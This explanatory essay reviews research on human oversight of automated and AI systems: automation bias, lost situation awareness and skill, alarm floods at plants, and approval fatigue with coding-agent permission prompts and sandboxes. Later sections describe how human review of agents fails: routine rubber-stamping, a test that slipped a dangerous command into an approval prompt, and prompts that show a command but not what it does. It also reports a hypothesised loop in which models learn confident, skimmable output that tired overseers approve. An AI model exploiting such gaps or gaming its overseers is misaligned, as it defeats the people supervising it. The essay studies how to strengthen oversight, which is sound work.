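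The two studies also measured different outcomes. Xu and colleagues found that seeing the AI's answer first increased deference, while Schlicker and colleagues found that delaying the answer did not improve accuracy. These findings are compatible, because less deference improves accuracy only if the answers people reject are wrong. Schlicker's experiment was also an extreme case. The AI's performance declined quickly and in the same order for everyone, and participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. A real system would more likely deteriorate slowly, or only for certain patients, which should be even harder to notice.

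A hospital that records doctors' first answers can also monitor how often they differ from the AI's. If the expected disagreement rate is 30%, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 14 percentage points in ten cases, but by only about three in 200 cases pooled from many doctors. A rise from 30% to 45% would therefore stand out in the pooled cases, even if no individual doctor had noticed a change. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a decline in the AI's performance. A rise could also mean that the patients have changed or that new staff are less accurate, so someone would still have to examine a sample of the cases.

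In written work, people can keep both their own answer and the AI's. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people each complete eight tasks, in which they answered customers' questions from a company document with the help of a language model that sometimes invented information. Cognitive forcing procedures, such as reading the document first or formulating an answer, improved the overall quality of the work but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented information. Some participants who had written a correct answer added the AI's text to the end of it, even when the two conflicted. A form that asks for a first answer should therefore also ask the person to resolve any conflict with the AI's answer before submitting.

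### Warnings about the case at hand

Since a first answer cannot settle a disagreement, a reviewer may need more information about the AI's answer in that case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way of providing it with 72 physicians trained to use AI. As in the earlier trial, the physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult AI recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

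The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the benefit came from the three cases with errors, the difference in those cases was about 15 points. The true benefit could be very small, but this is still stronger evidence for the cues than any of the heart-sound results provide for answering first.

The physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The benchmark figure seems the less likely cause, because it resembles the 96% that Schlicker's participants learned at the start, which may have made them defer too much. Physicians could use the traffic light to see which of the six recommendations to doubt.

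The cues gave physicians a second opinion from three other models. The cues may also have prompted them to think harder, as Qazi and colleagues imply by calling them a nudge. But a physician who simply followed the light would have scored better too, and would have moved their automation bias from ChatGPT to the light. To test whether physicians thought harder or just followed the light, the researchers could show a red light on some correct recommendations and a green one on some wrong ones. Physicians who examined the case themselves would do much better on these than physicians who obeyed the light.

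Planted errors may also make the method look more effective than it is. Other models may well recognise a mistake that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, because ChatGPT did not make it itself. But language models often have the same weaknesses, and when all of them make the same mistake, the light would be green. A fairer trial would use errors that the model made on its own, and report how often the light warned of them and how often it warned against sound advice.

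## Losing track of the situation and the skill to take over

A red warning light beside an AI diagnosis helps a physician only if they can work out what is wrong with the diagnosis. They need knowledge of the patient and diagnostic skill to do this, and relying on automation can weaken both. A physician can lose track of a case within minutes, but a few minutes with the file may be enough to catch up. Reading the file does not restore diagnostic skill, which fades over months without practice.

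### Situation awareness

Endsley's 2000 talk *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot might read the altitude, realise that it is too low for the terrain and foresee hitting a mountain.

A supervisor who is out of the loop has lost one or more of these levels, according to a definition that *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) takes from Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris. Many researchers also count lost manual skill as part of the same problem. It helps to distinguish the two, because either can occur alone. A veteran just back from lunch has the skill but doesn't know what happened during the break, while a trainee who has watched the screen all morning may know what is happening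 but not how to respond.

Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in 1995. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, under levels of control ranging from fully manual to fully automated. When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand, and slower decisions went together with lower situation awareness. People who had kept some control lost less situation awareness. Under full automation, people still knew the basic facts but understood them less well, probably because they had taken in the information passively, Endsley and Kiris thought. A reviewer reading a finished draft is in a similar position, seeing the same facts as a person writing it would but doing much less with them.

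Professionals have the same difficulty. Gouraud and colleagues describe research in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting aircraft on conflicting paths.

A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how a crew can lose track of the situation even when all the instruments are working. Endsley recounts that the crew accepted a late change of runway and typed "R" into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. The pilots took over a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They then steered back towards Cali while still descending, with no sign that they knew how close the mountains were. Their display clearly showed the route they had entered but no terrain.

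An AI agent's plan can mislead in the same way as that line on the display. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. The plan shows what the agent intended to do, and a supervisor who checks progress against it may never look at the files.

People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware tests showed them to be. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. These may both be true, since a driver with more time to look around can notice more at some moments and less at others. Asking reviewers how well they are following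 the work is therefore a bad way to measure their awareness.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the crash as a sign that operators may be unable to examine the situation and retake control when automation fails. The findings in the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, partly fit that description.

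The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet while the captain rested and two co-pilots sat at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and their readings began to disagree. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight control computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle.

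The co-pilots noticed the disconnection at once and said aloud that they had lost the speed readings. One of them took manual control and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying mostly kept it up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

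Loss of situation awareness describes the crew's part in this well. They noticed that the airspeed readings were missing but did not connect this to the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and they never diagnosed the stall. These are failures of understanding, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The crew also had no time to prepare, because the autopilot disconnected just as its own information became unreliable.

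The concept explains other parts of the accident poorly or not at all. It does not explain why the probes iced up. The co-pilots were also not slow to notice the failure, although the laboratory research would predict slowness in people who had been passively watching. Some of what they saw and heard would have confused anyone. No display showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the angle readings as invalid, and it started again when the nose came down and the speed rose. For a while, therefore, raising the nose silenced the warning and lowering it, which was the correct action, set the warning off again.

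The BEA found that the co-pilots had never had training in manual handling at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The accident therefore does not prove that automation erodes flying skill, because the co-pilots had probably never learned the skill they needed. Extra manual flying on ordinary days would not necessarily have taught it to them either.

The most useful lesson for AI agents is about handing over a task. An agent that gets stuck halfway through and asks a person to continue should report what it has already changed, what it was trying to do and which of its information may be wrong. The person also needs a way to pause the task while they read, which the pilots of Flight 447 did not have.

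### Levels of automation

If people lose track because the machine does too much, a designer can give some of the work back to them. Levels-of-automation scales describe how a job is divided between person and computer. In their 1978 report on undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale that runs from a person who does everything to a computer that acts on its own.

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) use a different ten-level scale. It divides work into four functions that people or machines perform: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Six of the ten levels show how the scale works.

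| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

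"Supervisory control" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the field. A writer who asks a chatbot for three versions of a paragraph and picks one is close to level 7. A programmer who watches an agent work and interrupts only when something looks wrong is close to level 9.

Thirty students tried this out in a simple computer task, in which they selected and eliminated coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation stopped three times and the student worked manually for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times and the student answered questions about what had been happening.

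Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies, perhaps because considering its suggestions was extra work. After a failure, though, the ranking changed. Endsley's talk reports that people were slowest to recover when they had lined up tasks in advance for the computer to execute. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a fuller account of the research by Endsley and Kaber (1999), likewise reports that automating the execution of tasks helped in normal running but hurt recovery after a failure. The paper also reports that situation awareness was higher when the computer did the selecting, which fits the theory less well. People may have had more time to look because they had less to decide.

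So having the person decide and the machine execute is not automatically a safe compromise. A manager who approves twenty jobs for an agent in the morning has made all the decisions, but by the afternoon may have little idea which job the agent is on or what state it has left the others in.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 to see whether this trade-off is general. When automation worked, more of it improved performance and, less strongly, reduced workload. When it failed, people who had been given more automation did worse and had lower situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about tall trees that *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* quotes as "the higher they are, the further they fall". The harm was most likely once automation went beyond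 helping people analyse information and chose actions for them.

Summaries of this work often omit the first half, the benefit on ordinary days. That benefit matters because a system that does better on ordinary days and worse on one bad day a year may still be the right choice. Endsley's own "automation conundrum" also concerns only the bad day. It holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to have the critical information and be able to take over.

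Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the trade-off in 2019. Most of the pooled experiments had used simplified laboratory tasks, but Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator. They did not find the expected effects of more automation, and they concluded that designers of complex workplaces should not count on those effects.

Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. They thought the automation was a poor choice for it, nobody had measured routine performance, and the measure of situation awareness was unsuitable. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect, and the operators' own ratings suggested the trade-off existed.

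Several of these objections are strong. A study that does not measure routine performance cannot show whether it trades off against recovery, and failing to find an effect in a small sample does not show that there is none. But the critics of the laboratory work also have a point. Control-room operators work in crews, follow written procedures and train for failures, and any of these could reduce the drop in performance when automation fails. Most people who review AI output have none of these, so in this respect they are probably closer to the students with the coloured boxes than to the nuclear operators.

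Researchers also dispute whether the scales are useful for design. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists several conceptual criticisms that Kaber himself discusses, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't answer the right design question. These criticisms seem fair. "Level 7" describes who generates the options and who picks, but not whether the person has ten seconds or an hour to choose or can see the evidence, so two offices at the same level could have very different catch rates.

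### Evidence that skills decline

Losing skill is in some ways a more serious problem than losing situation awareness, which can return in minutes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) collects much of the evidence for skill loss. Unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, according to general research on memory for skills.

In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots who normally relied on automation had kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where they were. In a separate study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a precision approach by hand more strongly than total flying experience did. This is a correlation, and pilots who enjoy hand-flying may both practise more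 and be better at it. Still, it suggests that extensive flying experience does not guarantee good hand-flying.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth.

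This before-and-after comparison had no group of clinics that went without AI over the same period, so the drop could have other causes, such as changes in effort or in the mix of patients, which Gan and Gan mention. Even if the AI system was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They could have got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen and searched less carefully when there wasn't one. A reminder might fix that habit, whereas a lost ability to recognise adenomas would need retraining. Testing the same doctors on recorded images with no time pressure would help to distinguish the two. If they still recognised adenomas as well as before, the problem would be in how they searched.

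In a programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards about what they had just used, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. How people used the assistant also made a difference. Because the developers were new to the library, the result is about skills failing to form rather than existing skills declining. It is most worrying for junior staff, who may spend years approving work of a kind they have never learned to do.

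The evidence on writing is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, and they take this as an early sign of cognitive harm. But people would be expected to show less brain activity when a machine does part of the task, whether or not they were losing skill. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare how well people write unaided after months with the tool and after months without it.

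Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They make a good case that using AI agents removes chances to practise, and they answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for someone to judge, they point out, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. But no one has demonstrated their full claim. Much of their evidence for current AI systems consists of self-reports and short experiments, and it mixes lapses of attention with lasting loss of skill.

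It is also unclear which skill a reviewer loses. A person who stops writing contracts and reads them all day gets less practice at drafting but more at reading, and good editors are not always good writers. But a reviewer may notice a missing clause because they remember having to write it. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people get worse at checking AI output once they stop producing such work themselves, so advice on how much practice they need is largely guesswork.

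Mitchell and colleagues raise another danger, which has no parallel in older automation. Developers train AI systems partly on people's reactions. If tired or poorly informed supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, and developers treat those approvals as success, later models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop and do not report observing it.

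### How a good checker can weaken its backup

Gan and Gan also model skill loss mathematically in an organisation that checks work with both people and an automated checker. When the checker works well, additional human skill prevents few further errors, so the organisation spends less on practice. The managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money. Gan and Gan's numerical example compares organisations with checkers of different quality.

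| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The figures are illustrative and not from a real workplace, but they show that a company cannot judge how well its staff would perform without the tool by how well they perform with it. The organisation with the best checker does no routine practice. After the checker fails, the organisation starts rebuilding its staff's skill, and the gap in detection shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods.

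Whether this organisation made a mistake depends on how often the checker fails. If skill stayed at its starting level throughout each failure, the better checker would let through fewer errors overall as long as it was out of service less than about 19% of the time. When failures are rare, the weak backup adds few errors on average. But an average is the wrong measure if errors during a failure are especially harmful, or if someone could time an attack for when the checker is down.

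The weak backup's d′ is about 0.9, compared with 2.3 for the stronger one, when both flag 5% of correct items by mistake. Staff can't raise d′ quickly, but they can change their criterion for flagging an item. If they accept a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the weak backup's detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. An office that loses its automated checks for a day should therefore tell its reviewers to flag far more items than usual and expect the extra work.

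Promising to retrain people when the need arises is not enough. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, skill declines by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If the job requires one unit of skill, the organisation has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units, to still have enough in the fourth period, after three rounds of loss. That is over a third more than the job requires.

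### Monitoring duties and callouts for reviewers

In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz draw on aviation for advice about AI. They like the co-pilot metaphor because it puts the person in charge and the AI in a supporting role. The metaphor accurately describes who has authority, but it is misleading about the daily work, because someone who approves AI drafts all day is doing the job of the monitoring pilot, who watches while the other pilot flies.

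Airlines deal with this by giving the monitoring pilot specific things to watch. A reviewer more often gets a whole document and an instruction to check it. A short written list for each kind of draft would do the same for reviewers. For a contract, one person might compare every amount and date with the agreed terms while another looks for missing clauses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from air traffic control in which experienced controllers continually test the AI system, collect the errors that colleagues in different sectors have seen, and decide where staff should use it. An office could also give one person this task, since a reviewer who sees only their own drafts may not realise that everybody is correcting the same mistake.

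Altitude callouts make the monitoring pilot check the altitude, and they let the other pilot hear if their understanding of the situation differs. Someone supervising an agent could do the same in writing by noting at each checkpoint, before opening the agent's summary, what they think it has changed, why, and what it will do next. These three items roughly match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Comparing the note with the agent's log would show whether the person had lost track or the agent had strayed from the task.

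A reviewer of a finished draft might make a callout by writing down the source of its most important claim before clicking "approve". The callout has to be something the reviewer can't supply without reading the draft, which rules out ticking a box marked "I have checked this". Even a good callout will become an empty routine if a reviewer has to make it 200 times a day, and the 747 pilots who missed a quarter of theirs had only three per flight. It is better to reserve callouts for drafts where an error would be serious.

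A manager could occasionally use the freezing screen from the coloured-box experiment as a test, pausing the work at a random moment to ask people a few factual questions, such as which files the agent has edited in the last ten minutes. This would be more informative than asking them how aware they feel.

### Practice without the AI

Some regulators require recent practice. Gan and Gan note that a US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Reactor operators also take an annual operating test.

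Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who oversee AI regularly do the underlying task without it. They also suggest moving staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. If a report takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes with AI, writing one in ten by hand raises the average time by half, from 10 minutes to 15. Writing one in twenty by hand raises it by a quarter. Many employers would refuse to spend that much extra time on every task, so they need to choose which skills to practice, based on what they could not do without if the AI system failed or changed.

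The pilots retained their manual skills better than their cognitive ones, which suggests that practice should concentrate on diagnosis and judgement. A lawyer gains little from retyping standard clauses but may gain a lot from reading a new set of facts and deciding what the contract has to cover. Sellen and Horvitz point out that airlines inject faults into simulator sessions so that pilots practise working out what has gone wrong as well as flying by hand. An office could similarly give a reviewer an agent's half-finished job with a hidden fault in it. The reviewer would have to complete the work without the agent, which goes further than catching a planted error.

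People can also swap roles with the machine. Sellen and Horvitz suggest considering where an AI system should monitor the person, as a spelling checker does. On some days the approver would write the draft and the AI would check it for mistakes. The approver would then stay in practice and know the material thoroughly, but the work would take longer and the approver would still have to judge the AI's comments.

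Counting practice hours does not show whether someone can do the job. The US Federal Aviation Administration had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that it lacked a good way to determine how often they did, and even an accurate count would not have measured their skill. An employer should test reviewers a few times a year with the AI tools switched off, on drafts with known errors. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model, because what reviewers have learned about the system's weaknesses may no longer be true of the new version. Endsley recommends refresher training for the same reason.

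## Too many alarms and approval requests

Knowledge and skill are little use to an operator who can't find the one important warning among a hundred others. Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants learned this from accidents in which the control room had plenty of warnings. AI agents that keep stopping to ask permission now create a similar problem, called approval fatigue.

### Three Mile Island

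At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

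The operators missed several signs of the leak. Eleven minutes in, an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, above the 200°F that one procedure gave as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve leaked slightly even in normal running, so the operators were used to readings near 200°F and no longer took a high reading as a warning. They put this one down to leftover heat.

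The number of alarms explains only part of the accident. A light on the panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Their training had also taught them to worry about overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission found that without this cut the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of noticing their mistake, but would not have fixed the misleading light or the training. Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms at the design stage but never resolved it.

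### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. A 1997 report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that a vessel's outlet valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel until it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke out through a corroded pipe.

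In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Many were unnecessary, and the important ones did not stand out. Acknowledging alarms at that rate takes time away from working out what is wrong. The operators had hours to notice the simple fact that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, but they missed it. The investigators also blamed displays that did not help the operators understand the state of the whole plant.

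The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary* concludes that each alarm should have a documented operator response and that there should be no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor.

### The alarm standards

Two documents turned these lessons into general practice. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation followed with the standard ISA 18.2 in 2009. Both define an alarm strictly as a signal that requires the operator to respond in time. A signal that requires no response belongs on a display or in a log.

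For every proposed alarm, a team writes down what causes it, what the operator should do, how long they have and what will happen if they do nothing. The team rejects many alarms at this step. It then prioritizes the rest by how serious the consequences would be and how soon they would follow. A common target is 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, because a high-priority label doesn't help operators decide what to handle first if most alarms have it.

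The guidance also sets limits on alarm rates. During normal operation, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, and more than one a minute is unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator can manage about ten alarms in the first ten minutes, and more than 100 is excessive. The operators at Milford Haven had 275 alarms in 11 minutes.

Some nuisance alarms go on and off repeatedly because a measurement hovers around the limit. Engineers can stop this by adding a short delay or a gap between the "on" and "off" settings. Other nuisance alarms stay on for days because somebody set the limit wrongly or nobody has repaired the equipment, as with the hot pipe alarm at Three Mile Island. When one failed pump sets off ten alarms, engineers can suppress the nine that follow from the first. But a delay uses up seconds in a real emergency, and a suppression rule can hide an important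 alarm in a situation its designer did not foresee.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If a share p of cases have a fault, the detector catches a share H of them and it wrongly flags a share F of the sound cases, then

share of alarms that are real = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are faulty, and a detector catches 95% of the faulty cases but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 95 of the 100 faulty cases and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

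| Cases with a fault | Detection | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |

Better detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, while a lower false alarm rate triples it. In the last row, the AI model improves but its checking tool does not, and nearly all the output the tool flags is now correct.

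The same arithmetic applies to a tool that flags doubtful sentences. In a report of 1,000 sentences, ten of them wrong, it would flag 59, of which nine or ten would be wrong. At two minutes per flag, a reader would spend about two hours checking them, or 12 minutes for each error found. That is worth the time for a court filing but probably not for an internal memo.

### The cry-wolf effect

After enough false alarms, people respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. In experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in 1995, most people responded to about the share of alarms they expected to be real. If 16% of alarms were real and people expected that, they would answer about one in six. Since they can't tell which alarms are real, they would ignore about five-sixths of the real faults. Answering every alarm would be better whenever missing a fault is more than about six times as bad as having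 to check an alarm.

Joachim Meyer separated two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting when it gives a warning, and reliance is doing nothing when it gives none. In the report with 1,000 sentences, the 941 unflagged ones together contain half an error on average, so a reader can reasonably skip them. If the tool caught only 60% of errors, a reader who skipped the unflagged sentences would miss four. A designer who reduces false alarms by making the tool less sensitive therefore encourages compliance but makes reliance more dangerous.

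In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while missed faults mainly reduced reliance. People who have stopped believing a system's warnings apparently also stop trusting it when it is silent.

Frequent false alarms do not always lead people to ignore true ones. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts about possible collisions at five US air traffic control centres, where nearly half the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded later. They could judge each alert against their own view of the traffic, and often they had already turned an aircraft before the alert sounded. A person who sees only one line of code that an agent wants to run has much less information for judging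 the request.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

Coding agents often ask for approval before they run a command, contact a website or change a file outside the project. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under manual approval, 720 of these actions would have interrupted the user with a request. An automatic reviewer refused seven of the 720. If those seven were the only ones that deserved refusal, about one request in 103 would have been a real alarm.

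Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. High approval rates are weak evidence of inattention, though both posts treat them as a sign of it. A perfect reviewer of OpenAI's 720 prompts, for example, would have approved 99% of them.

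The second post also reports a much better test, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code and replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the company's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

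The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands or may not have expected anything dangerous. They also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, which could have made them careless. The study comes from the company that sells the automatic alternative, and the post does not give the number of harmless prompts that testers refused. Still, a real user would have to be several times more careful than these testers to match the classifier.

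The two companies' figures allow a rough estimate of how much time users spend when they are asked to approve every action. If each of OpenAI's 720 prompts takes ten seconds to read, a user who catches all seven bad actions spends about 17 minutes per catch, and a user who catches only 13.6% of them spends about two hours per catch. Reading every prompt is then worthwhile only if the average bad action would do more damage than the time spent catching it is worth.

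Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the danger did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavier users may hear of more incidents, but the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reports from volunteers, so they are better for comparing groups than for estimating how common the habit is.

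*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than growing trust. A company that counts approvals as evidence of satisfaction could therefore be misled.

### Why developers changed the prompts

Developers of coding agents say they moved away from constant prompts largely because users were getting around them. Trębacz and colleagues say too many prompts make people less safe because some users turn off the restrictions entirely, some write rules that are much too broad, and some approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that began with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic reports that a quarter of its users' interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission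 checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they do not show how risky automatic approval is overall.

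Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the prompt shows the command and not its result. Even an alert user who saw only one prompt a day would have to open the script to judge it.

Many permission prompts would not qualify as alarms under ISA 18.2, because the only sensible response to them is to click "approve". Unlike a chemical reaction, a prompt waits for an answer, so the plants' rate limits do not apply directly, but they give a sense of scale. Someone who answers 200 prompts in an eight-hour day gets one every 2.4 minutes on average, about four times the acceptable rate in EEMUA 191.

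### What each alternative gives up

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction in Claude Code's prompts from sandboxing. But people no longer review what the agent does inside the sandbox, so it can still ruin the project it is working on. The boundary also has to be in the right place, and Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation.

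Risk-based prompts appear only for certain kinds of action. Codex, for example, requests review before the agent edits files outside permitted folders or visits a new website. This resembles setting alarm priorities. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide in advance what counts as risky, when the same action can be harmless or serious depending on the circumstances. Uploading code to a company store, for instance, is routine if the store is private but leaks the code if it is public.

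Users could also set the rules themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| | User approves every action | Model screens actions first | User's own rules |
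|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed the decision until the prompts appeared, and people then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The screening model had sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, so every failure in that group involved a person approving the action. Showing people fewer prompts, with a larger share of real alarms, did not make them more careful.

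However, 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment does not show what fewer prompts would do for someone who gets hundreds. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they had not requested but might well have wanted. It is harder to defend permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 59% of the people with their own rules approved when they saw the prompt.

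Batch review replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Users can approve a plan before the work starts, and some evidence suggests that they take this more seriously, since Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may be rejecting plans because they prefer another approach, so this does not prove that they would notice a dangerous step. Users who approve only the plan also give up control over details, because an agent can depart from it. Users can instead review a batch of finished actions, but this comes too late to prevent harm, which is acceptable for a reversible edit but not for a leaked password. It also works only if someone does the review, and only 20% of the developers that Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

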